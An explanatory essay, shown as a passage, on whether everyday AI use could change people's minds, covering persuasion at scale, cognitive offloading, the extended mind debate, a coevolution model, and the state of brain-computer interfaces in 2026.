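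But scale can matter more than the size of each effect. If a thousand people each ask a different friend for advice, the friends' mistakes will partly cancel out, whereas if they all ask the same AI system, its mistakes will push them in the same direction. A shift of two points, too small for anyone to notice in themselves, could then decide a close referendum. Competition between AI companies may not prevent this, since the three companies' models all pushed the student essays in a similar direction. People who never use AI could also be affected. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, one well-connected source spread its preferred word to people who had no contact with it. *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira, Shergill and Laban, 2026) argues that habits people form with chatbots could spread in the same way.

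But shared sources don't always produce shared opinions. British viewers had only three television channels in the 1970s and still disagreed about politics. Rival campaigns with equally persuasive AI would push voters in opposite directions. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would sit through a 14-minute argument without being paid. The reply is more convincing for the advice and editing that people ask chatbots for every day, which can influence them without anyone running a campaign. Even there, chatbots could move people together towards the truth, as happened with the accurate algorithm and the conspiracy theories.

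The long-term effect depends largely on whether small shifts add up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of a conversation had gone after months. But someone who consults a chatbot every day will have another conversation long before the effect of the last one wears off. Their views might keep shifting, as people's judgements of the faces did over 300 trials, or they might settle after a few weeks. The longest trials of daily use described here lasted only four weeks.

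## Could everyday use of AI add up to a fundamental change of mind?

Nobody can yet measure what thirty years of using AI would do to a person, so for now any answer has to rest on argument. Some psychologists expect practised skills to decline, but not basic abilities such as working memory. Some philosophers think a mind can extend into the tools a person relies on. If so, a heavy user's mind may have changed already, even if her working memory stays the same.

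### Why basic abilities may hold up

Cash, Kelly and colleagues, in *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short review published in 2026, argue that any damage will probably stay close to the tasks people hand over. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. People acquire and keep skills through practice, so handing the practice to AI weakens the skill.
2. Basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention underlie every skill, and they are stubborn. Even people who deliberately train them hardly change them.
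3. So years of offloading may cost people particular skills while leaving most of the underlying abilities intact.

Decades of attempts to train the mind support the second step. In the late 1970s, a student known as S.F. spent more than 230 hours repeating strings of digits read out to him. His limit rose from an ordinary seven digits to 79. S.F. was a keen runner, and he had learned to group the digits into running times. When the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase switched him to letters, he could manage only about six. He had learned a skill for remembering digits, but his short-term memory was much the same as before.

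Larger studies have found the same pattern. Adrian Owen and colleagues (2010) had 11,430 people do brain-training exercises on a computer for six weeks. The participants improved at every exercise they practised but not at other tests, even closely related ones. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had reported in 2008 that a demanding memory exercise raised scores on tests of fluid reasoning, which would have been an important exception. But Thomas Redick and colleagues (2013) found no such gain when they compared people who did 20 sessions of the exercise with people who practised a different task. Cash and colleagues cite a review concluding that the small changes training does produce come mainly from using existing capacity more efficiently.

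Almost everything people do exercises basic abilities such as working memory. An accountant who lets AI write all her emails still has to follow conversations, drive in traffic and remember why she went upstairs. AI would have to take over most of her waking life to deprive her working memory of practice.

### Hard to raise, but how hard to lower?

An ability might still fall even if attempts to raise it have failed. Extra food won't make an adult taller, but a child who goes hungry for years may end up shorter than she would have been. The training studies also added only a little mental work to ordinary lives for weeks or months, while heavy use of AI would take mental work away for decades.

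Retirement is a closer comparison, since many people do much less demanding mental work afterward. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis (2010) compared the United States, England and other European countries, where pension rules lead people to retire at different ages, and concluded that early retirement worsened memory among people in their early sixties. Norma Coe and Gema Zamarro (2011) also used pension ages to separate cause from effect, but found no effect on cognition. Given these conflicting results, long disuse might weaken a basic ability, at least in later life, but there is little reason to expect a large loss.

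Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling is an exception. Extra years of education seem to raise IQ scores by a few points, so an activity can apparently improve more than one skill if people start early enough and continue long enough. But Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) found that education was associated with better scores on particular tests, not with higher general intelligence. If they are right, schooling is weaker evidence that basic abilities can change. But if schooling does improve basic abilities through years of effortful reasoning, students who let a chatbot do the reasoning in their homework might lose part of that benefit.

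For adults, the argument for resilience is good but incomplete. It makes a broad collapse of attention or reasoning unlikely, but Cash and colleagues claim no more than that, and they say it is far too early to be certain about long-term effects.

### Otto's notebook

All of this assumes that a person's real mental ability is what she can do without her tools. Clark and Chalmers rejected that assumption in *The Extended Mind* (1998).

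Clark and Chalmers started with the computer game Tetris, in which a player has to see whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Turning the shape in her head takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and good players do this partly to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that could rotate shapes as fast as the computer. Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. They asked why the button should be any different, when the only obvious difference is that the computer does the work outside her skull.

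The rule behind this, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers applied the same rule to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for her, so Clark and Chalmers concluded that he also believed it before he opened the notebook, which would make the notebook part of his mind.

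### Does a chatbot meet the conditions?

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because of how he uses it, so not every notebook would qualify. He consults it constantly, can easily get at its contents, and automatically trusts what he finds. He also wrote the entries himself after accepting them as true, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this last condition was necessary.

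Few people use a chatbot as constantly as Otto uses his notebook, which he can hardly leave the house without. OpenAI's weekly figures don't show how many do, because they count anyone who uses ChatGPT at least once in the week. Some programmers probably come close during working hours, and a person whose agent follows their email and calendar all day would come closer.

Access is easy for anyone with a phone and a signal, but unlike access to a paper notebook, it depends on a company. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many users were attached to, and restored it for paying customers only after complaints. According to New Scientist, Clark has worried that people could become vulnerable if online AI services became unavailable. But a tool that occasionally fails can still count as part of the mind, since the brain also loses some abilities every night in sleep.

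Many people meet the trust condition by trusting chatbots more than they should. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which people solved puzzles with access to a chatbot. Participants often submitted the chatbot's confident wrong answers, and many still did so when correct answers earned a bonus. People who scored higher on fluid intelligence were less likely to do this. On this account, the people whose minds would most clearly extend into a chatbot are those who check it least. Checking everything a chatbot writes is sensible, but it would also prevent the chatbot from becoming part of one's mind.

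The hardest condition for a chatbot to meet is that the user has already accepted the information, as Otto had with each entry in his notebook. A saved note about a user's allergies meets this condition because she supplied the information, but an answer to a question she has never considered does not. Dropping the condition would imply, absurdly, that a trusting user already believes whatever the chatbot would tell her about Bolivia's third-largest city, even if she has never wondered about it.

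The case for extended thinking is stronger than the case for extended belief. If a student and a chatbot spend an hour working out an argument, each responding to the other, the exchange resembles the player turning shapes on the screen. But it matters who is in charge. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, separates who carries out a mental operation from who sets the goal, decides what counts as a good answer and makes the final judgment. A student can let AI do most of the writing and still direct the work. If she accepts its framing, standards and conclusion, it seems more natural to say that she got someone else to think for her. *The Extended Mind* predates tools that can take over thinking in this way, and *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate category for them, between creating something oneself and extending one's mind with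 a tool. The risks it discusses include atrophy of creative ability and alienation from one's own work.

### Attached to a mind, or part of one?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that something can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. Kidneys can filter blood only because the heart pumps it through them, but the heart doesn't filter blood. Similarly, a notebook can be essential to Otto's thinking without doing any of it. Adams and Aizawa joked that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil thinks that two plus two is four because it is coupled to a mathematician.

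Adams and Aizawa also proposed that something belongs to the mind only if its meaning doesn't depend on convention. They argued that a thought about a museum passes this test, but Otto's notebook fails it, since ink on paper means something only because people have agreed on how to read it.

Clark replied that nobody thinks the pencil does arithmetic alone. A single neuron doesn't either, yet neurons are parts of a mind because of what they do in the whole system. In his view, the notebook also counts because of its role in the system, and coupling allows it to play that role. On the test about meaning, he pointed out that people can picture a diagram or a written word, and these mental images also get their meaning from convention. In a doctoral thesis on the dispute, O'Regan argued that the test can't settle whether a tool is part of the mind or merely helps it, and that the debate had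 stagnated as a result. He recommended looking for a different mark of the mental.

A chatbot is a harder case. Its answers get their meaning from convention, as Otto's notes do, but it also processes information in ways that nobody specified, and philosophers disagree about whether its internal states mean anything in themselves. If they do, the chatbot would pass Adams and Aizawa's test, but it would start to look like a second mind. A man who asks his wife for every address relies on her as Otto relies on his notebook, yet most people would still say the couple have separate minds.

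Critics can also accept all the facts about Otto but describe them differently. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts the extended mind with embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings that remain outside the mind. Both descriptions fit what Otto does, so experiments on chatbot users are unlikely to show which is right.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argued that people by nature build thinking systems out of brains and other materials, and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. On that view, the question is whether the combined system thinks well. Go offers an encouraging example. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than five million moves that professional players made from 1950 to 2021. They found that after an AI program beat the world's best players in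 2016 and 2017, the professionals' moves became better and more original, though they competed without AI.

### Children who never learn to do without it

We can learn little from the training studies or the Go players about a child who grows up with a chatbot. An adult who stops writing essays already has the skill and rarely loses it completely. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork (1992) distinguished how well someone has learned something from how easily she can recall it now. Disuse makes a well-learned thing hard to recall but doesn't erase it, which is why a woman who returns to French after twenty years progresses faster than a beginner. She also remembers what good French sounds like, so she can tell when a translation is clumsy.

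A child who never learned to build an argument has no such skill to revive later, and may not notice when a chatbot's argument is bad. Later learning also depends on earlier learning, so a pupil who never understood fractions will struggle with algebra at fifteen, even if she is willing to learn.

Deaf people provide some of the clearest evidence that an ability can be harder to form late than to recover or extend. Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi (2002) compared adults who had learned American Sign Language at similar ages, well after early childhood. Some had learned to speak before going deaf, while others had little access to any language in early childhood. The second group was much worse at judging sign language grammar. But they had missed nearly all language during the years when it normally develops, whereas a child who uses a chatbot misses some practice at composing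 sentences. Nobody knows whether composition or reasoning depends on timing in anything like the same way.

Clark and Chalmers suggested that when children learn with a tool, their brains develop to complement it. They had language and classroom aids in mind, and saw this as a reason to treat tools as part of thinking. The same process could leave a child very capable with AI but unable to manage without it. Whether that counts as damage depends partly on whether she will ever have to do without AI, and on whether she can judge its answers if she has never had to produce her own.

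There is very little direct evidence. In *Lower engagement of cognitive control, attention, modulation networks and lower creativity*, a preprint, researchers scanned the brains of 15 children aged six and seven and 16 adults during a five-minute creative conversation with ChatGPT. They measured coordination, or how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. Adults showed stronger coordination both within and between networks involved in control and attention. Higher creativity was associated with stronger coordination within the control networks in adults but not in children.

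This study can't show that ChatGPT harms children's brains, because the researchers compared children with adults and didn't compare how either group did with and without ChatGPT. Brain networks of this kind keep maturing into adulthood, so children might have shown the same difference while talking to a teacher or watching a cartoon. The title mentions lower creativity, but the abstract reports no difference between the two groups' creativity scores. A five-minute conversation also can't show the effects of growing up with AI.

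### Reasoning, knowledge and machines in three equations

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* uses mathematics to explore how small effects might build up over decades. It has three variables. X is fluid reasoning, Y is accumulated knowledge, and Z is the capability of machines. The researchers put X and Y on a scale like that of IQ, where 100 is the average for a young adult. Without AI, with the coefficients rounded, the human part is:

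dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 + 0.161X − 0.155Y

The left-hand sides are yearly rates of change. Each ability gets a constant input and loses a fixed share of itself every year. Each also supports the other, because reasoning helps people acquire knowledge and knowledge gives them something to reason with. The researchers chose the numbers to imitate ordinary ageing, with reasoning falling from 100 to 88 between the ages of 20 and 60 and knowledge rising from 100 to 105. These endpoints are illustrative, not measured averages. The equations balance when X is 87.7 and Y is 104.5.

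In the third equation, machine capability, Z, grows much faster than human minds change, so Z can be treated as equal to its ceiling, K + 0.22X + 0.31Y. K is what machines can do independently of human ability. When K is zero, the ceiling is 51.9, which the researchers matched to the test scores of a leading AI model from 2025.

AI then changes the coefficients. The change in each one is a maximum effect, positive or negative, multiplied by a factor H:

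H = R⁴ / (R⁴ + 1)

R is machine capability divided by a combined score for X and Y. H is close to zero when machines are weak, a half when their capability equals the combined score, and close to one when their capability is far above it.

The outcome depends on AI's maximum effect on each coefficient. Reasoning and knowledge support each other, so both end up lower if AI worsens any one coefficient and higher if it improves any one. If AI worsens some and improves others, the outcome depends on the relative sizes of those effects. Suppose AI makes reasoning decay 10% faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If it improves that conversion by less than 10%, both abilities end up lower. Between 10% and about 19%, knowledge rises while reasoning still falls. Above that, both rise.

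Suppose that in one run AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge, as it might if people stopped working things out for themselves, and that the maximum effect is −1.5 times the link's normal strength.

1. Before AI, reasoning adds 14.1 points a year to knowledge and the constant input adds 2.1. Forgetting removes 16.2, so knowledge is stable.
2. Machine capability is 51.9 and the combined human score is 95.7, so R is 0.543 and H is 0.080.
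3. The link weakens by 1.5 × 0.080, or 12%. Reasoning now adds only 12.4 points a year, so knowledge begins to fall by about 1.7 points a year.
4. Lower knowledge gives less support to reasoning, which falls too and then adds still less to knowledge.
5. The equations balance again when reasoning is 76.8 and knowledge is 83.3.

A 12% change in one link would eventually cut reasoning by 12% and knowledge by 20%. After five years, knowledge would be down by about six points and reasoning by only one or two.

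The sign of the maximum effect alone determines the direction of the change, and the researchers chose that sign because nobody has measured the effect. With +1.5 in place of −1.5, the same equations settle at about 101 for reasoning and 130 for knowledge. The model shows that a modest, persistent effect could grow through feedback, but it is not evidence that AI has such an effect.

In the model's most dramatic result, knowledge collapses. In the same run, raising K lowers the balance point, and just below K = 12 the abilities balance at about 51 for reasoning and 33 for knowledge. Above K = 12, the model has no stable level of knowledge greater than zero. But with the researchers' standard settings, this happens only if the maximum effect is stronger than −1.23 times the link's normal strength. Sufficiently powerful AI would then make reasoning destroy knowledge, and it is hard to see how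 a chatbot could do that. Parents, employers and governments would presumably respond long before average scores fell to 51, but the equations don't include this. They also have no separate term for how much people use AI, so in the model a better chatbot changes everyone's mind equally.

### What data the model would need

To estimate the four maximum effects, researchers would have to test the same people without AI every year or two, probably for a decade or more, on both unfamiliar puzzles and knowledge. They would also need records of what each person used AI for, and a comparison group that used it much less. The model's creators know of no such record covering several years.

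Even good data would be hard to interpret. People tend to do better on a test they have taken before, which could easily hide a loss of one or two points in reasoning. Differences between generations can look like effects of age. Existing data on ageing also don't show how much of people's knowledge depends on continued reasoning. The researchers put that share at 87% in their calibration. Collapse would require a maximum effect of −0.89 if the share were 100%, or −1.87 if it were 70%. Estimates of R are also uncertain, partly because the 2025 model scored zero for storing long-term memories. Leaving memory out of the machine's score raises H from 0.080 to 0.211, which would more than double the immediate effect in the run above.

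### How the answer depends on "fundamental"

Everyday use of AI probably won't produce a fundamental change in adults' minds, if that means a change in their basic abilities. The training studies make a large gain unlikely, and a large loss would require far more disuse than is possible in most adults' lives. The answer is much less certain for people who start using AI in early childhood.

If a new physical basis for thinking counts as a fundamental change of mind, the answer depends on whether thinking can happen outside the head. On Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis, it can, and some heavy users of AI already do part of their thinking on a company's servers. But the thesis also covers the notebook that their fictional Otto uses as his memory, and the clay tablets on which people did sums thousands of years ago, so this kind of change began long before AI. AI could still move more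 thinking outside the head, and unlike paper, it can take over the reasoning as well as the record.

The remaining possibility, a change in habits of thought as large as the one literacy made, seems the most likely way for AI use alone to meet the standard. It wouldn't require anyone to lose an ability. Someone can have a good working memory and still never work through a problem before asking AI about it, just as Luria's villagers could reason well but would not do so from a stranger's premises. Cash and colleagues list AI's effect on people's disposition to think among the open questions. An IQ test would be a poor way to answer it, because people take the test without their phones and are told to try.

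## Could AI be connected to the brain, and when?

Someone who consults a chatbot all day still thinks only with her brain, unless the extended mind thesis is right. A brain-computer interface could change that, but most devices now in trials only read signals from the brain, so that paralysed people can type, speak through a computer or move a robotic arm. Merging with AI in any strong sense would also require sending signals into the brain, which is much harder.

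### How a device reads intention

When a woman who has lost control of her mouth tries to say "pat", her motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, still produces the commands. A speech interface turns them into words roughly like this:

1. Electrodes detect electrical activity. One that sits a fraction of a millimetre from a neuron can pick up its spikes, the millisecond pulses with which neurons signal to each other. One on the brain's surface picks up field signals, the blended activity of thousands of cells or more.
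2. A computer turns the signals into numbers, for example by counting the spikes at each electrode every 20 milliseconds. With 256 electrodes, that makes 12,800 numbers a second.
3. To train the decoder, researchers show the woman sentences and ask her to try to say them. Because they know which sounds she was attempting, a neural network can learn which patterns go with which sounds.
4. When she later says what she likes, the network estimates how likely each speech sound is at each moment. It may be unsure whether she said "pat" or "bat".
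5. A language model settles the matter by working out which words are likely together, such as "pat the dog". The computer then displays the sentence or reads it aloud.

News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes the same sequence in a trial of Connexus, an implant made by the Texan company Paradromics. Matthew Willsey, the surgeon who implanted it, compared the process to dictating a message to a phone. To move a cursor, the decoder produces a speed and direction instead of sounds.

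These devices detect attempts to move rather than thoughts in general, although the boundary between the two is not perfectly sharp. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% of words correct from a vocabulary of 125,000. Paradromics also found distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech in its first participant. But a person who imagines saying a sentence has already put the thought into words, and nobody has shown that a decoder can read a thought before that.

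### Speech since 2023

In 2023 two Californian teams showed that speech decoding could be fast. Francis Willett and colleagues worked with a woman who had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. They reached 62 words per minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, with about 24% of the words wrong. Sean Metzger and colleagues, working with a woman paralysed by a stroke, reached 78 words per minute from a vocabulary of about 1,000, with 25% wrong. Both error rates are too high for important conversations, such as those with a doctor or a bank.

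Nicholas Card and colleagues largely solved the accuracy problem in 2024. Using the large vocabulary, they decoded the speech of Casey Harrell, who also has ALS, with 97.5% of words correct, but at only about 32 words per minute. In a 2025 preprint they reported that he had since used the system at home for more than 4,800 hours, at about 56 words per minute, with up to 99% of words correct in tests. He can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). His speech is slower than "fluent" suggests, since people usually converse at about 160 words per minute, but he can hold a conversation and do his job.

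If only correct words count, the 2023 rate of 78 words per minute falls to about 58, and Harrell's rate of 56 falls to about 55. Speed has hardly changed on this measure, but the words have become reliable enough for daily life. Researchers have also reduced the delay. Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues (2025) turned Harrell's brain activity directly into sound within about a fortieth of a second, which let him change his intonation and sing simple tunes. Listeners understood only around 60% of the words, so for now he has to choose between clear speech and immediate speech.

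Harrell's implant connects to a computer by a cable plugged into his skull. Connexus sits entirely under the skin, with a thin wire from the brain to a wireless transmitter in the chest. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant, who retains limited speech, had used it to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone. The company quoted two error-free sentences but gave no overall speed or error rate, so the demonstration is stronger evidence about the hardware than about the decoding.

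### Devices and trials at the end of 2026

Placing electrodes closer to neurons gives more detail but does more damage. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the first operation with the implant made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of Noland Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. Several threads slipped out within weeks, and he could no longer control a computer cursor with the implant until Neuralink changed the software. The company says it obtained better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants, according to *Neuralink* (2026), Tesla Mag's digest of its announcements.

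Synchron, a New York company, threads its device through the jugular vein into a blood vessel near the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull. In June 2026 it was preparing a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device, as Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported. By November it had halted an earlier-stage trial of the device's second version. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) attributes the halt to poor performance in the cable that carries signals from the implant. Synchron said it had found no safety problem.

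Neuralink reached the pivotal stage first. On 25 November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would let it begin a trial called LINK in people with ALS. Permission to run a trial does not allow the company to sell the implant, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

In March 2026 China's regulator approved the sale of NEO, a brain implant made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, for people whose spinal injuries prevent them from grasping things. NEO has only eight electrodes, which sit on the dura, the membrane around the brain. When they detect that the patient wants to close his hand, an inflatable glove closes it for him. All 36 trial patients improved their grip to some degree, according to the state news agency report carried in Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*.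 China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported in July that a patient in Shanghai had become the first to receive NEO commercially. That month a more ambitious Chinese implant, NeuroXess's device that sits beneath the dura, entered a fast-track review, according to Qi (2026), in *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*.

According to Chinese reports, NEO is the first approved device of its kind in the world. A broader definition would include NeuroPace's implant, which detects the start of an epileptic seizure and responds with electrical pulses. The FDA approved that implant in 2013, before NEO was approved.

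| Device | Position | Electrodes | People | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | In the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 | Pivotal trial permitted, November 2026 |
| Paradromics Connexus | In the cortex | More than 400 | First long-term user, June 2026 | Early trial, recruiting across the US |
| Precision Neuroscience Layer 7 | On the surface of the brain | 1,024 | 37 by April 2025, all temporary | FDA clearance for up to 30 days |
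| Synchron Stentrode | In a blood vessel | 16 in the first version | 10 with the first version, a few with the second | Early trial paused |
| Neuracle NEO | On the dura | 8 | 36 in trials, then commercial patients | On sale in China |

These numbers are small for a technology that some people expect to transform humanity. On 31 December 2025, Musk promised "high-volume production" and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. Neuralink had 21 participants in late January and reported "30+" in late November, so it seems to have added about one a month.

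### Why sending signals in is harder

Researchers can build a decoder without understanding the brain's code, because they know which sentence the participant was attempting and the network only has to find patterns of brain activity that go with it. To put a sentence into the participant's mind, they would need to know which neurons to activate and when, and nobody knows that for most thoughts. They also can't copy the pattern from another person, because two people who know that Paris is in France have probably stored the fact in different neurons.

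The tools are also crude. Neighbouring neurons normally fire at different moments, but a pulse of current activates many at once, along with nerve fibres passing nearby. Too much current can damage tissue or set off a seizure, and every pulse drowns out the faint signals other electrodes are recording.

Sending signals into the brain works best where it has an orderly map. High and low notes activate different places along the inner ear, so a cochlear implant with around twenty electrodes can convey speech. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues (2021) stimulated the map of the hand in a paralysed man's cortex whenever his robotic arm touched something, and the typical time he took to move an object fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. Eduardo Fernández and colleagues (2021) placed 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years. The electrodes produced spots of light from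 which she could recognise some letters. There is no known map like this for ideas.

Well over 100,000 people have received deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease. It changes how a brain circuit behaves without conveying a message, much as a pacemaker changes how the heart beats.

### Better memories and altered selves

The best evidence that an implant could improve a basic mental ability comes from people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) showed eight of them a picture and, after a delay, asked them to pick it out from several. The researchers recorded two connected areas of the hippocampus and built a model that used activity in the first to predict activity in the second when a patient remembered correctly. As the patients looked at new pictures, the researchers stimulated the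 second area with the pattern the model predicted. Short-term memory improved by 37%, and memory over longer delays by 35%.

The timing and pattern of stimulation seem to matter a great deal. Joshua Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring area in 49 patients without using such a model, and the patients' memory got worse. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated part of the temporal lobe only when a decoder predicted that the patient would fail to store a word, and recall improved by about 15%.

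These gains would count as a fundamental change if they lasted and extended to everyday life, but the experiments took place over days in hospital. Epilepsy often impairs memory, so the stimulation may have partly reversed that impairment. Nobody has shown that it would help a healthy person, whose hippocampus may already be producing good patterns.

Implants can also change what people want. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a Dutch man who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much about music, but some months into the treatment he became devoted to Johnny Cash and listened to almost nothing else. When the implant's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

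Even a device that only reads brain activity can alter a person's sense of self. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy whose implants warned them of coming seizures. One woman felt that she and the device had become one. After the manufacturer ran out of money, surgeons removed the implant against her wishes, and she said she had lost part of herself. Another participant felt distressed and less in control. Six interviews are too few to establish how common such reactions are, and the woman may have been describing relief from the fear of seizures, which an effective drug might also have given her.

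### The case for merging, and its dates

Musk wants interfaces for more than medicine. Since before he founded Neuralink in 2016, he has argued roughly that AI will overtake unaided people, that people who can't keep up will lose control of their future, and that a faster connection would let them keep up. He thinks output is the worst bottleneck, since people can take in a whole picture at a glance but have to reply with their voices or thumbs.

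In 2017 he told the writer Tim Urban that Neuralink hoped to sell a product for severe brain injuries in about four years, and that people without disabilities could use the technology in eight to ten years. The first date passed three years before Neuralink operated on anyone. Neuralink will almost certainly miss the second date too, since it is unlikely to have a product for people without disabilities between 2025 and 2027. The company now plans to begin putting implants in healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*.

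Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post that most guesses in Silicon Valley for when humans and machines will merge fall between 2025 and 2075. He also wrote that the merge had already begun with phones and social media, which is as loose a definition as Kurzweil's "brain extender". In January 2026 he and others launched Merge Labs with $252 million to develop interfaces that need no implant in brain tissue. The company thinks about its goal "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). Paradromics also expects its platform to support "direct AI interaction" eventually, but gives no date.

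The boldest prediction is still Kurzweil's, that people will connect the neocortex to remote computers in the 2030s. That would require devices that both read and write neural activity in the parts of the brain where the code is least understood. Existing implants are nowhere near this. Arbaugh's implant reads his attempts to move, and if he asks a chatbot a question, he reads the answer on a screen. Some descriptions suggest a closer connection, such as Vance's statement that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

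### How many bits per second?

Musk's argument depends on how much faster an interface could be than a mouth, which is easiest to judge in bits, the standard unit of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For text:

bits per second = words per minute × characters per word × bits per character ÷ 60

Typists conventionally count five characters to a word. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry about 4.75 bits. But English is predictable, and a reader who sees "q" learns almost nothing from the "u" that follows. By having people guess the next letter, Claude Shannon (1951) estimated that each character carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits. At one bit per character:

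- Harrell at 56 words per minute: 56 × 5 × 1 ÷ 60 = 4.7 bits per second.
- Ordinary conversation at 160 words per minute: 160 × 5 × 1 ÷ 60 = 13.3 bits per second.

A different figure for the entropy of English would change both results by the same proportion, so Harrell would still transmit about a third as much as an ordinary speaker.

Neuralink's figures look better, but they measure clicks on randomly chosen targets. Tesla Mag says several participants have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the range it gives for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Someone who hits one square a second on a grid of 900 transmits log₂ 900, or 9.8, bits per second, because the next square is unpredictable. The same participants typed at up to 40 words per minute, which is only 3.3 bits per second by the formula above.

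Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that these numbers are close together for a reason. They calculated the information rate of many deliberate activities and kept getting about 10 bits per second. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so memorising one arrangement takes about 65 bits. One champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, which gives 11.8 bits per second. Fast typing comes to about 10. They estimate that the senses gather around a billion bits per second and that the brain discards nearly all of them. They predict that Musk would communicate through a brain implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him as well.

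### Don't eyes and ears already do this?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar objection about input to the brain in *Superintelligence* (2014). The retina can already send the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and it connects to a visual cortex that has evolved to interpret them. A woman reading a contract is limited by how fast she can understand the words, so a cable that delivered the text faster wouldn't help. Bostrom added that brains don't store information in a common format, so nobody could load a fact directly into one, and that a healthy person can get most of the benefits of an implant from a screen, without surgery.

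Bostrom's point about the retina doesn't address Musk's worry, which is about output. But if Zheng and Meister are right, the brain limits output, not the thumbs. An interface can restore a paralysed man to ordinary speed, which matters a great deal to him, but it wouldn't take anyone much beyond that.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski (2025) dispute the figure itself, arguing that it leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious control that keeps a person upright on a moving bus. An interface might use some of that. It might also detect a reader's confusion before she notices it, so that an AI could rephrase a paragraph without being asked. That would be convenient, but far from merging her mind with the AI. People who want to direct powerful AI may not need more bandwidth anyway, since a manager can set a hundred people to work with one sentence.

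The best reply is that a merged chip would work as part of the brain rather than exchange messages with it. The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres, joins the brain's two hemispheres. When surgeons cut it to treat severe epilepsy, a patient may be unable to name an object shown only to her right hemisphere. When it is intact, the hemispheres work together without having to pass explanations back and forth at 10 bits per second. A chip connected in the same way could, in principle, add to a person's working memory or reasoning instead of giving them more to read.

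This answers Bostrom in principle, but makes the engineering far more demanding. Going from 1,024 electrodes to 200 million connections takes between 17 and 18 doublings. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording (2011) found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that rate, reaching 200 million would take more than 120 years. In 2025 Neuralink planned to exceed 25,000 channels per implant by 2028, a pace that would reach 200 million in about 12 years if sustained. A useful link might need far fewer connections than the corpus callosum has. But even with enough connections, researchers would still have to work out what signals to send, unless the brain learned to use the chip by itself, as it learns to use a cochlear implant.

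### From patients to healthy people

An implant for a healthy 25-year-old would have to last for decades or be easy to replace, because few people would accept brain surgery every few years to upgrade it. Nathan Copeland, a paralysed American, has had working electrodes in his brain since 2015, longer than almost anyone, but they have lost some of their signal.

The surgery may be quite safe, but too few people have had it for anyone to know. Neuralink reported no serious device-related harm when it had 21 participants. Even if the true risk were 13% per person, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 21 people would be harmed, so this record can't rule out a risk that high. To show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 participants with no serious harm. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that studies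 are small, sometimes overlap and often lack long-term follow-up, and warns against treating any of the designs as generally safe.

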